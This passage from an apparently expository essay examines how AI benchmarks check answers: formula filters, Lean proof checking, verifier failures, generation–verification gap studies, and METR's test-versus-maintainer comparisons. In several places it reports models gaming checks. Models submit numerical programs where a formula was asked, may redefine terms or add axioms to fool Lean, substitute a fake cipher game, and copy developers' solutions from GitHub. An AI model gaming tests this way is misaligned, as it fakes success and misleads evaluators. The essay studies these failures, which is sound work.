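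Γ(1/4)² / (8√π) + Γ(3/4)² / √π,

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions.

A match to 20 digits doesn't prove that a formula is right. A sum of five unrelated constants, each multiplied by a whole number of up to six digits, can match almost any target that closely by coincidence. This formula is much more convincing because it has only two short terms and agrees with the integral to 140 digits. The paper also derives it. Other formulas that pass the check remain what Wang and colleagues call high-confidence conjectures until somebody proves them.

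The problem statement shows only the first few digits of the number, to discourage models from fitting a formula to it. This gives little protection when the statement also contains the integral, because a model that can run code can compute as many digits as it needs.

### Right number, wrong kind of answer

A more common weakness of numerical checks is that when the problem asks for a formula, a model can submit a program that evaluates the integral numerically, and the number will match. HorizonMath therefore has a language model inspect each answer for forbidden operations, such as numerical integration, root-finding and constants typed in as decimals.

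This filter rejected 50 answers that had passed the numerical check from GPT-5.6 Sol running in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Only ten of that system's answers counted as solutions, giving it a score of 9%, compared with about 53% without the filter. The filter also rejected 43 such answers from GPT-5.4 Pro and four from Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model. Wang and colleagues think the GPT models had more of these rejections partly because they attempt more problems.

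The marking therefore depends on a model's judgement. Wang and colleagues admit that the filter may miss a clever loophole or reject an unusual but legitimate formula. The rules are also partly a matter of convention, because mathematicians have no single definition of a closed form. HorizonMath allows any special function in a particular software library, so adding a function to the library could make a forbidden answer permissible.

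Epoch AI has had more trouble with false rejects. In July 2026 it withdrew two problems because their verifiers might have missed correct solutions. One was to construct a surface with unusually many singularities, which are points where the surface isn't smooth. A month earlier, Epoch AI had found that this problem's verifier couldn't handle one possible way to construct such a surface.

The other, described in Epoch AI's *Find an algorithm to determine if a knot has unknotting number one*, asked for a general method of deciding whether a single crossing change can undo a knot. A program can check a matrix completely, but it can test a method on only some of the infinitely many knots the method must handle, and only within a time limit. It could therefore reject a correct method that is slow, or accept a faulty one that happens to pass the tests.

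Epoch AI later withdrew a third problem, which asked for a counterexample to a conjecture about stretched Littlewood–Richardson coefficients, certain whole numbers in algebra. Epoch AI was no longer confident that any counterexample would be small enough for the verifier to check, so the problem might have been impossible to pass even if a counterexample exists.

These faults are hard to find in advance because nobody has a correct answer to test the verifier on. Epoch AI tests its verifiers on variants with known solutions, and has people and AI models review the code. These checks catch ordinary bugs, but the real solution may use a construction that none of the variants needed, as with the surface.

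Some verifiers also provide strong evidence of a solution rather than proof. Epoch AI gives the example of factoring certain large integers within a set time, which specialists believe would require a mathematical breakthrough. A program can confirm that the factors are right, but not that the method works on other numbers.

### Stored answers and human graders

Before Open Problems, Epoch AI built a more conventional benchmark, FrontierMath Tiers 1–4. Mathematicians wrote hundreds of original problems and solved each one. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. The model submits a short program that returns its answer, usually a whole number or a formula, and a marking program compares this answer with the stored one.

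The mathematicians who wrote the problems could show that each had a solution, but they could still make mistakes. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that a revision in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems:

| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems before the revision | 300 | 50 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 |
| Problems left | 295 | 43 |

Some corrections may have changed only the wording, so the share of wrong answer keys may be lower than 42%. Even so, a 42% correction rate is strikingly high for problems that experts had written and vetted, and far above the 5% of questions found faulty in the second audit of BrowseComp, possibly because a long calculation gives its author many chances to make mistakes.

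The Hadamard problem has no answer key that could be wrong. However, every problem in the older benchmark has a right answer, and its marking program needs no special mathematics. Builders who choose between the two formats risk errors either in the answers or in the verifiers, and the 2026 revisions suggest that neither kind is rare.

Human experts can mark problems that fit neither format. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on proofs from current research, chose ten problems whose authors had solved them in at most 12 pages. In October 2026, thirty reviewers spent two days marking answers from five AI systems. The best system, ProofCouncil, solved nine. GPT-6 Astra, ProofCouncil's base model, solved seven on its own.

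The reviewers noticed things that a checking program would miss. For instance, only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten answers cited earlier work adequately. But running GPT-6 Astra on all ten problems cost $36, while marking the answers took many specialists. Checking is therefore the expensive part, and the organisers have to repeat it for each new set of answers.

### Asking for a proof that a computer can check

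Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, argue that a benchmark of checkable objects leaves out most of research mathematics. The great majority of open problems ask for a proof of a general statement, and no single object would settle them. (Epoch AI agrees that its format favours combinatorics and number theory, and adds that AI may turn out to be especially good at problems of this kind.)

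A problem Paul Erdős posed in 1931 shows the difficulty. The goal is to find a set of n positive whole numbers in which every selection of numbers has a different sum and the largest number is as small as possible. The set 1, 2, 4, 8 works, and its largest number is half of 2⁴. The set 3, 5, 6, 7 is slightly better, because its largest number is 7/16 of 2⁴. Erdős conjectured that the largest number is always at least some fixed positive fraction of 2ⁿ, however large n is.

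No single set can refute the conjecture. A set with a fraction of 0.1 would show only that the limit, if there is one, is no higher than 0.1. Refuting the conjecture requires a proof that sets exist for every fraction, however small. GPT-6 Astra found such a proof in 2026. The best earlier construction had a fraction of about 0.22.

*FrontierMath Erdős* can accept such a proof because the model writes it in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from definitions, earlier theorems and a few standard axioms. This check doesn't depend on the subject, so the same verifier works for every problem. The model may prove either the conjecture or its negation, so a false conjecture is still a usable problem. A problem has no answer only if its conjecture can be neither proved nor disproved from the axioms.

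The benchmark has 68 conjectures. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose them from 652 unsolved problems as the most interesting and difficult. Each is important enough that a human solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal.

A model pushed to produce a proof may also attack the checker, as models did with the cipher referee. It could redefine a term so that the conjecture becomes trivial, prove a similar-looking theorem, or add the conjecture as an axiom. Lean also accepts unfinished proofs that use the placeholder "sorry", giving only a warning. Adamczewski and Bloom use a checker called Comparator, which requires the statement and all its definitions to be identical to a trusted copy. It allows only three standard axioms and rechecks the whole proof with the kernel in a separate environment. An error would then have to come from the kernel,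 Comparator or the isolation between the environments, which is much less code to trust than 50 separate verifiers.

### Scores on formal proofs

*OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) uses the same approach on 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, a public database of sequences such as the primes. OEIS Open Lite is a random sample of 100 of those conjectures.

| Test | Conjectures | Budget for each | Best model | Resolved |
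|---|---|---|---|---|
| OEIS Open | 492 | $50 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 30% |
| OEIS Open Lite | 100 | $200 | Claude Fable 5 | 44% |
| FrontierMath Erdős | 68 | $300 | GPT-6 Astra | 3% |

Claude Fable 5 resolved 44% of the sample from the encyclopedia and none of the Erdős conjectures, although it had a larger budget for those. Both tests required a Lean proof for a conjecture that nobody had settled, so the difference comes mainly from which conjectures the builders chose. Many of those in the encyclopedia have had little attention, so being unsolved is weak evidence that they are hard. Of the encyclopedia conjectures, 47% belong to sequences whose entries list no links or references, and one prolific mathematician, Zhi-Wei Sun, proposed 37%.

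GPT-6 Astra's 3% is a rough figure because it represents only two conjectures. Adamczewski and Bloom made further attempts with larger budgets and varied set-ups, and the model eventually resolved five of the 68, including the one from 1931. It resolved one conjecture in all six attempts, at costs from $47 to $271, and two others only once in three attempts. Computing for the five cost more than $220,000 in total, compared with roughly $20,000 for the original run. A further 172 attempts on other conjectures in the set produced nothing.

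Each tenfold increase in spending also raises scores on OEIS Open by around ten percentage points. More elaborate agents and a library of 476,000 mathematics papers made no difference.

A failed attempt is hard to interpret, because the model may have found a proof and been unable to write it in Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives an extreme example. An OpenAI model's disproof of another Erdős conjecture, about how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart, took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because the argument relied on a deep theorem that the 18-page version could cite but Lean's library didn't contain. A model with a budget of $300 might have no hope of writing out such a proof in Lean, even if it had found one.

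Epoch AI had three reasons for not using Lean in Open Problems. It wanted to measure mathematical ability separately from the ability to formalise, it wanted to include problems that are difficult to state in Lean today, and it worried that models might exploit obscure bugs in Lean, which is still maturing. The third reason looks weaker because Epoch AI has already had to withdraw problems because of custom verifiers. The first remains strong, since the Hadamard matrix needed no formalising and anyone could check it on a phone.

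### Whether the statement is the right one

The kernel guarantees that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement matches what the mathematician meant. A mismatch is less likely for statements about integer sequences, which mostly use whole numbers and basic arithmetic. But an AI agent translated the conjectures for OEIS Open, and Adamczewski expects some translations to be wrong. When Adamczewski rechecked Claude Opus 4.8's proofs with Comparator, the total fell from 147 to 144. Comparator rejected the proofs of five conjectures whose Lean versions had an unusual defect, and accepted two proofs on which the earlier checker had run out of resources.

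Fifty of the statements in *FrontierMath Erdős* came from an existing public collection. AI tools translated the other 18, and Bloom read each one to check that it matched the original problem. A person can read a short statement much faster than a long proof, so Lean still removes most of the checking work. The remaining work requires someone who knows both the problem and Lean.

That work can pile up when many proofs are released at once. In October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 open problems, after trying about 4,000. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted complete Lean proofs for 42% of the 372 results. A few days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired 14. Only 78 of the 372 results were counterexamples, so a benchmark that accepted only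 checkable objects would have missed most of the results.

A Lean proof verifies only the statement it formalises, and in the Poincaré disproof that statement leaves out some of what the accompanying papers claim. The formal theorem is the negation of the conjecture, which one exotic sphere is enough to establish. The papers also argue that there are infinitely many exotic spheres, which the Lean proof doesn't cover. They give a second route to the disproof through Khovanov homology, a tool from knot theory. Morrison (2026), in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, reports that this route has no Lean proof yet, "so maybe it is nonsense!" Morrison, who helped develop the theory behind it before turning to Lean, has published a plan for formalising the argument and invited readers to have their own AIs work on it.

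## Whether checking stays easier as models improve

A program that checks a Hadamard matrix of order 668 does the same multiplications whoever produced the matrix. When a fixed program does the marking, checking therefore costs the same however strong the solvers become. What disappears is the difficulty of the problem. Nobody could produce the matrix before August 2026, and now anyone can copy it from the web. (A stronger solver may also find a loophole that weaker ones missed, as when a GPT model substituted a fake cipher game for the real one. That makes the verdict less reliable but no more expensive.)

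When the checker is a model, checking may not stay easier than solving. Of the tests in earlier sections, HorizonMath uses a model to look for forbidden operations and *AICrypto* uses two to grade its proofs, while grading BrowseComp without an answer key would require a model to check every clue. Better models make better checkers, but they also make mistakes that are harder to spot, and only experiments can show which effect is larger.

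### What a model gains by filtering its answers

*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines the generation–verification gap as the accuracy a model gains by filtering its own answers. The model answers a question many times, judges each answer, and discards the ones it rejects. The gap is the share of correct answers among those it keeps minus the share among all its answers.

Suppose a model is right 40% of the time and, when it checks its own answers, accepts 90% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it keeps 36 of the 40 right ones and 12 of the 60 wrong ones. Of the 48 it keeps, 75% are right, so the gap between its accuracy with and without checking is 35 percentage points.

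Now suppose a better model is right 90% of the time, but its errors are subtle enough that it accepts 60% of them. Of every 100 answers, it keeps 81 of the 90 right ones and 6 of the 10 wrong ones, so about 93% of the answers it keeps are right. The gap has shrunk to 3 points, partly because there was little room to improve. If the model had still accepted only 20% of its errors, it would have reached about 98%.

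Odds separate the two causes. Filtering changes the odds that an answer is right as follows:

odds after = odds before × (share of right answers accepted ÷ share of wrong answers accepted).

For the first model, multiplying odds of 2 to 3 by 0.9/0.2 = 4.5 gives 3 to 1. For the second, multiplying odds of 9 to 1 by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 gives 13.5 to 1. The multiplier measures how well the model tells its right answers from its wrong ones, regardless of how often it is right. The filter leaves the odds unchanged when the multiplier is 1 and lowers them when it is below 1.

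Song and colleagues account differently for the limited room to improve. Their relative gap is the gain on each question divided by the largest possible gain, averaged over all questions. If every question were alike, the relative gap would be 35/60, or 58%, for the first model and about 31% for the second.

### Size and training

Song and colleagues measured the gap in families of open-weight models that had not yet been trained to follow instructions. Each model answered every question 128 times. On school mathematics, the smallest models gained nothing from filtering. Among the rest, the relative gap grew steadily with training computation, at least when the model reasoned about each answer and then scored it from 1 to 10. The absolute gap showed no such trend.

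The team also had models check one another. A stronger checker increased the gain, and a stronger solver reduced it. If solvers and checkers improve together, the two effects oppose each other.

Even when a problem is much easier to check than to solve, a model may gain little or nothing from filtering its answers. On 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles, the largest Qwen-2 model solved 8.8%, and filtering added 17 points. The model a tenth of its size solved 2.1% and gained nothing, although a grid that small is quick to check. No Qwen-2 model gained as much as one point on trivia questions, where a model that doesn't know a fact usually has nothing to check its guess against.

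The gap between checking and solving can also shrink when a model trains on its own answers. Song and colleagues repeatedly trained models on their own filtered answers, and the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same rate for small and large models. The models' answers also became less varied, so a large number of attempts was less likely to include a right answer than before.

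*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for newer models. The study tested 37 open-weight models on nine tasks, including 3-SAT, Sudoku and competition mathematics. Models that were better at solving did not gain more from checking themselves, and the strongest families, Qwen3 and DeepSeek, gained almost nothing. This seems to contradict the growth that Song and colleagues saw.

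Lu and colleagues suggest that the strong models already check their work while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those from two older families. If they are right, a gap near zero means that another round of checking adds nothing, not that checking has become as hard as solving. The phrase counts are weak evidence, though, because a model can write "let me check" without checking anything. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier analyses in which most of these apparent checks had little effect on the final answer.

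Models were better at checking answers from other model families than from their own. The more a solver's answers resembled the checker's own, the more wrong answers the checker accepted. A model used as a grader should therefore come from a different family than the model under test. If a test compares models from every major company, no single grader can meet this condition, so the test needs at least two.

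The mathematical and logical tasks gained most from checking and the factual ones least. How much work a check takes depends on which methods the checker knows. For example, there is a shortcut for checking a matrix product, although Lu and colleagues say there is none. To test whether A times B equals C, a checker can pick a random column of numbers x, multiply it by B and then by A, and compare the result with C times x. For 100 × 100 matrices this takes about 30,000 multiplications, compared with a million for computing the full product by the school method, and a wrong C almost never passes if the random numbers come from a large range.

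Chen and colleagues asked whether learning to solve problems also teaches a model to check them. They trained small Qwen models either to solve mathematics problems or to judge their own solutions, then had them judge another model's solutions. The table shows how often the models judged correctly.

| Model size | Before training | Trained to solve | Trained to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
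| 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that training a model to solve problems doesn't improve its checking. Results from the two smaller models support this, but the largest model's checking improved nearly as much from learning to solve as from learning to check. There is clearer evidence that learning to check improves solving. Models trained only to check solved about as many problems as those trained to solve (38.4% and 38.9% for the largest), and the largest used about a quarter as many tokens when trained to check as when trained to solve. Both kinds of training, even the training to check, relied on a fixed program that compared final answers with stored ones.

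A model can also learn to check solutions to a problem that it can't solve. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained a model with a billion parameters on Hamiltonian cycles, which are round trips through a network that visit every point once. On new networks, the model picked a valid trip over an invalid one 99.3% of the time, but it never produced a valid trip itself.

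Their proof explains how both can be true of one model. The model scores an answer by how much training has raised the probability of producing it. Suppose training raises the probability of every valid trip tenfold and of no invalid one. The model can then distinguish valid trips from invalid ones perfectly, but if it started with a one-in-a-billion chance of producing a valid trip, it still has only a one-in-100-million chance. The experiment used pairs of orderings of the same points, and an invalid ordering may go wrong in several places, so spotting a trip with a single missing link could be harder.

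### Errors that are harder to spot

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and 14 open-weight models check one another's answers to about 4,400 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. The checkers had no answer key.

Harder problems led checkers to reject more correct answers. The checkers often solved the problem themselves and compared results, so a checker that made a mistake in its own solution would reject a correct answer. On the hard problems, 39% of false rejections contained such a mistake. But difficulty had no consistent effect on how many wrong answers the checkers caught.

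Wrong answers from stronger solvers were harder to catch there. In mathematics, the checker Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a weak solver, but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B, a strong one. Even if the checker had accepted every right answer, keeping only the answers it accepted would have multiplied the odds of an answer being right by 1/0.32 = 3.1 for the weak solver and by 1/0.83 = 1.2 for the strong one. Weak solvers tended to contradict themselves or make other obvious mistakes, while strong ones would make an early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reason consistently from it.

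The comparison is fair because Zhou and colleagues used only problems that every solver had answered wrongly at least once. It supports the second half of the worked example, where the better model's errors were harder to catch. However, it keeps the checker the same while the solver improves, and a test builder can replace the checker with a newer model.

A better checker didn't always help. On problems of medium difficulty, checking improved steadily with the checker's ability to solve problems. On hard mathematics problems, it levelled off at about 65%, where guessing would score 50%. When used to filter strong solvers' answers, GPT-4o helped little more than a 7-billion-parameter model, and neither raised accuracy by more than about 10 points. Filtering helped weaker solvers more. On one group of 181 problems, filtering with GPT-4o cut Gemma2-27B's lead over Gemma2-9B from 10.3 points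 to 2.5.

These experiments mostly used problems with short answers. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can mark proofs, using 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to 80 recent problems from mathematical olympiads. Mathematicians spent more than 500 hours marking all 1,860 steps. They counted a step as wrong if it contained a mistake, lacked a proper justification or built on an earlier wrong step. By this standard, 58% of the steps were right. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were right throughout.

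The team then had 29 models mark the same steps. Pandit and colleagues report two kinds of average of the share of right steps accepted and the share of wrong steps caught, and from these one can work out the shares themselves:

| Checker | Right steps accepted | Wrong steps caught |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98% | 14% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98% | 10% |

GPT-5 did best, and both of its shares were about 79% or higher. The weak checkers failed by approving nearly everything. All three models in the table would look excellent if they were judged only by how many correct proofs they accept.

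The open model gpt-oss-120B rose from 61 to 75 on the team's main score when it reasoned at greater length. Taking a majority vote among up to 16 quick judgements by a smaller model from the same family hardly helped, perhaps because the quick judgements all missed the same errors. The models are now over a year old, so their scores are weak evidence of how well today's best graders would do.

Pandit and colleagues also had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 check their own solutions. On nearly every problem, the share of steps a model judged correctly was higher than the share it had got right, which the team takes as a sign that checking is easier than solving. But this test is easy to pass. If a model approved every step, it would judge only the right steps correctly, so the two shares would be equal. For the first share to be higher, the model only has to reject more wrong steps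 than right ones. Claude Sonnet 4 passed, although it missed more than half of the wrong steps in the benchmark as a whole.

### Remembered facts

For facts, the gap between producing an answer and checking one depends on how often a model has been trained on them. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, invented 150 facts, such as the name of a cure for an imaginary disease, and trained eight open-weight models on ten sentences about each. After each pass through the sentences, they asked the models to produce the fact ("What is the cure?") and to judge a proposed answer ("Is this the cure?").

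Every model learned to judge the facts before it could produce them. With more training, the gap between the two abilities closed in most models. Further training on unrelated facts reopened the gap, because the models lost the ability to produce the old facts much faster than the ability to recognise them.

The team then changed the answers and trained the models on the new versions. The models produced the new answers but accepted both old and new ones as correct, since no training sentence marked the old ones as wrong.

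Davidson and colleagues looked for the same pattern in GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3, using share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The models could neither produce nor judge answers about rarely mentioned facts, but could do both for widely reported ones. For facts between these extremes, they were better at judging answers than producing them. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time, accepted the right score 80% of the time, and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time.

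These figures make the gap look larger than it is, because a guess is much more likely to be right on a yes-or-no question than when producing a score. A model that could produce half the scores and guessed at random on the others would judge 75% of proposals correctly. GPT 5.4 averaged 84%, so only about 9 points come from scores it could recognise but not produce.

Song and colleagues' finding that models gain nothing on trivia is compatible with this. They filtered answers the model itself had produced, and a model that gives a wrong answer probably finds it plausible. Davidson and colleagues supplied the wrong answers, which were likely easier to reject.

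More reasoning did not meaningfully improve the models' accuracy at either task, and the gap was wider in the smaller versions of both models. Outdated facts are the bigger concern for someone building inverted questions. When asked whether a song had held a certain place in the American charts in a given week, both models were more likely to accept the song that held it in a neighbouring week than another song from the top ten. BrowseComp questions often depend on details like these, such as a player's former team, so a model that checks clues from memory could accept an answer that was true at a different time.

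### Counting searches

A grader with web access can look up such details. Zeng, He and colleagues (2025) measured how much work this takes in *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* by counting how often a model called its search tool. The first number in each cell is the average number of calls for solving a question, and the second is the average for checking a proposed answer. GAIA is a set of easier questions for AI assistants.

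| Test | GLM-4.5 | Qwen3-2507 | K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 75.3 / 18.0 | 32.4 / 11.3 | 27.8 / 11.2 |
| BrowseComp-ZH | 48.3 / 9.0 | 18.8 / 9.7 | 38.2 / 6.3 |
| GAIA | 17.4 / 10.6 | 9.7 / 7.9 | 6.2 / 5.8 |

On BrowseComp, solving took 2.5 to 4.2 times as many searches as checking. The true ratio is larger because most attempts at solving failed. GLM-4.5 answered 19% to 27% of problems correctly in a single attempt, so it needed several attempts for each correct answer. On GAIA, K2 needed almost as many searches to check an answer as to find one.

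The count measures how much work a check takes, not whether its verdict is right, but Zeng and colleagues also tested whether the checks were useful. When GLM-4.5 attempted each of 100 BrowseComp questions eight times, its most common answer was right for 35.7% of them. Another 24 attempts per question raised this to 40.8% and took about 560 extra searches. Having the model check the answers from the first eight attempts, and giving more weight to those it rated highly, raised accuracy from 35.7% to 45% with about 100 extra searches, so checking was the better use of effort. It was still far from perfect, since at least one of 32 attempts was right for 67% of the questions.

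None of the work covered here tracks the same question over several generations of models, but the GAIA figures suggest that the gap between solving and checking would narrow as models improve. As a question becomes easy for a model, solving it takes fewer searches, while checking the answer still means looking up each clue. A model that guesses the answer from memory and searches only to confirm it, as many now seem to do on BrowseComp, does about as much work to solve a question as to check one.

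### When producing is easier than checking

For some tasks, checking has never been easier than solving. A solution to a programming contest problem has to work on every permitted input, so refuting a faulty one requires finding an input on which it fails. *Can Language Models Falsify?* (2025) tested models on faulty solutions submitted to Codeforces, a contest site, and reports that the models often couldn't find such an input, even when they had a correct solution to compare with. Once someone finds a failing input, running the program on it confirms the fault in moments.

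John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that the usual intuition that checking is easier than solving is circular, because people are thinking of problems in NP, where checking is easy by definition.

In Wentworth's counterexample, checking an answer is harder than producing one. The task is to write a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops running. Anybody can do this, for instance by writing a program that prints a word and ends, but no method can decide for every possible program whether it halts.

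In a comment on the post, Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied that this compares an easy case of producing with a borderline case of checking. A worker asked for a pile of sand more than 6 inches tall can make one that is 12 inches tall. Checking whether a pile of 6.0000001 inches qualifies would take very precise instruments, but the customer can ask for a taller pile. Similarly, someone who receives a program and can't tell whether it halts can ask for one that obviously does.

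Wentworth answered that the real difficulty is an adversary who looks for a submission that fools the checker, so the checker has to be right about every possible submission. Sending back doubtful cases doesn't help if the bad submission looks fine. For example, writing secure software is easier than confirming that someone else's software is secure. Peer review seems easier than writing a paper only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every error.

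Christiano conceded that it is very hard to tell whether software has a security flaw, but said it is usually easy to confirm a flaw that somebody has found. One AI system could therefore look for flaws in another's work, and people would only have to check what it reports. Wentworth replied that people would mostly fail to notice the cases where this doesn't work, so not having seen any is weak evidence. He suggested looking for such cases in a contest for deliberately unreadable code. Christiano answered with entries from a similar contest, in which people hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code. He said laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone pointed them out. Another reader objected that fixing one reported flaw after another never shows that none are left.

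Both are right about different tests. Builders who ask for a certificate already follow Christiano's advice to send back whatever they can't check. A reader in the same discussion gave the example of a number that is the product of two primes. It is easy to make, but it is hard to recognise only if its maker keeps the primes secret. A test can require the solver to supply the primes, just as it can require a satisfying assignment, a cipher key or a proof in Lean. Rejecting whatever can't be checked means rejecting some correct answers, such as the Lyapunov functions that the checker couldn't confirm in time.

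Cipher-breaking tests also rely on Christiano's point about flaws. No referee can quickly confirm that a new cipher is secure, because the cipher would have to resist every possible attack. *CryptanalysisBench* therefore tests models on breaking ciphers rather than designing them, since one working attack proves that a cipher is broken. The Codeforces task has the same form, and it makes a good test question because the hard part is finding the failing input.

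Wentworth's objection applies to tests that can be checked only by establishing a claim about all cases. For example, an inverted question is sound only if no other answer fits the clues. Similarly, a model has reconstructed a hidden program only if its version matches the original on every input, but the builder can try only some inputs. Epoch AI's withdrawn question about unknotting numbers had the same weakness.

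The objection also applies to tests whose answers are easy to check, because the checking program must reject every possible wrong answer. A solver that gains by passing is in effect the adversary, whether or not it intends to deceive. Lean limits the danger by relying on a small kernel that many people can inspect, but nobody can inspect a model grader that way. If developers train a solver to satisfy a model grader, they reward any errors the grader misses as well as right answers.

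## What success on checkable problems says about real work

When a program confirms the factors of a large number, the solver has indisputably found them. But people usually test a model on such a problem to learn what else it could do, such as repair a company's software or plan a study, not because they need the factors. Success on the test may not predict success at that other work, because problems that somebody built may differ from problems that arise by themselves, and work that a program can check may differ from work that it can't.

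### Planted bugs and natural ones

The first difference has already appeared in mathematics, for example when the two tools for finding Lyapunov functions ranked in one order on generated systems and in the opposite order on published ones. Software testers have studied it for longer, because they plant bugs to measure how well their tools find them. With natural bugs, a tester can count how many a tool finds but not how many it misses, because nobody has a complete list.

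LAVA, a system that Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues described in 2016, plants bugs automatically. It works in three steps:

1. It runs a program and tracks which parts of the input the program reads but hardly uses.
2. It adds code that makes the program misuse its memory whenever four of those bytes equal a chosen number.
3. It stores an input that triggers the bug, which proves that the bug is there.

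Four bytes can take about 4.3 billion values, so ordinary inputs almost never trigger the bug. The LAVA team tried two bug finders on four programs with more than 2,000 planted bugs in total, and the tools found under 2% of them. Three years later, a tool called REDQUEEN found more bugs in each program than the team had listed, because the list left out planted bugs that the team had failed to trigger. REDQUEEN tracks which values a program compares its input with and copies those values into the next input. This also helps on ordinary software, but it suits LAVA's bugs perfectly because each one depends on such a comparison. The rise from under 2% to more than the listed total is therefore weak evidence of how much better the tools had become at finding natural bugs.

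In *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (2021), Bundt and colleagues compared planted bugs with natural ones. They ran eight fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of altered inputs and wait for a crash, on 20 programs for a total of more than 80 years of processor time. The fuzzers found many planted bugs but none of the 50 known natural ones. The two kinds lay in very different places relative to the main path that fuzzers explore. Newer planting methods had made planted bugs harder to find, but they were still much easier to find than natural ones.

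Zero out of 50 probably exaggerates the difference. The natural bugs in released software are the ones its developers' testing missed, so they are harder to find than the average programming mistake. A fairer comparison would include the bugs programmers catch within the hour, but hardly anyone records those.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) describes how OpenAI trained models to criticise code. Contractors inserted subtle errors into code that ChatGPT had written, so the team knew which errors the critiques should catch. The team also tested the models on errors that ChatGPT had made unprompted, and people who compared the critiques found that the models caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did. So training on inserted errors can help models find natural ones. But a collection of natural errors includes only those somebody has already noticed, so this second test can't measure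 how many errors a model misses.

### Code that passes its tests

The other doubt remains even when every task is natural. The clearest evidence comes from programming, because many software projects have unit tests, short programs that run the code and compare its results with the expected ones. A project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, consider much more than the test results.

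METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, compared the two kinds of verdict in its *Research Update* (2025). It gave 18 real jobs from two large open-source projects to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The original developers had spent an average of 1.3 hours on each job. The agent couldn't see the tests the developers had written for their own solutions, and its code passed all of them 38% of the time.

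METR's staff then read 15 of the agent's proposed changes and judged that none was ready to merge (add to the project's official code) without substantial extra work. The table shows how many changes had each kind of fault.

| Fault | 11 changes that failed the tests | 4 changes that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
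| Formatting or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems of code quality | 64% | 50% |

Passing the tests was associated with having a working main function, and apparently with little else. However, the second column covers only four changes. If half of all passing changes were good enough to merge, all four would still fail one time in 16. The failures were also fairly quick to fix. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a change that had passed, about a third of the time the original job took.

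(Several runs had nothing to do with programming skill. The agent found the developers' own solution on GitHub, the site that hosts the projects, and METR excluded those runs.)

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) examined the same question on a larger scale and with better judges. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 bug reports and feature requests from open-source projects, and unit tests check the solutions automatically. Four active maintainers from three of those projects reviewed 296 changes by five models, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. METR told them to ignore whether a change included new tests, a requirement that the agents in the earlier study had almost never met.

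Maintainers don't always agree with one another, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate gets an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, about half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged, and the models scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the tests.

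The adjustment is uncertain because it is based on only 47 changes. The true acceptance rate for human work could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, which would put the adjusted score in the example anywhere from 62% down to 42%. METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. Without any adjustment, tests and maintainers differ by 35 points on average, so there is clearly a gap, but its size is uncertain.

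The tests give the same result every time but measure only something narrow. Maintainers judge what a user cares about, but they contradict their own projects' decisions about a third of the time.

Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* warns that tests written to confirm one particular change may fail another solution that works just as well. This seems to have been uncommon in METR's sample, where false accepts were far more frequent. The maintainers looked at failed changes for 27 of the problems and would have accepted a change for only one of them.

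METR notes that the models had only one attempt, whereas a human developer usually gets comments and revises. Better instructions might well remove many of the faults in style and project conventions. The study therefore shows that a score of 60% on SWE-bench doesn't mean a model will resolve 60% of a project's problems unaided, but it leaves open whether the same model could do so with a reviewer's comments.

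### Jobs that come without tests

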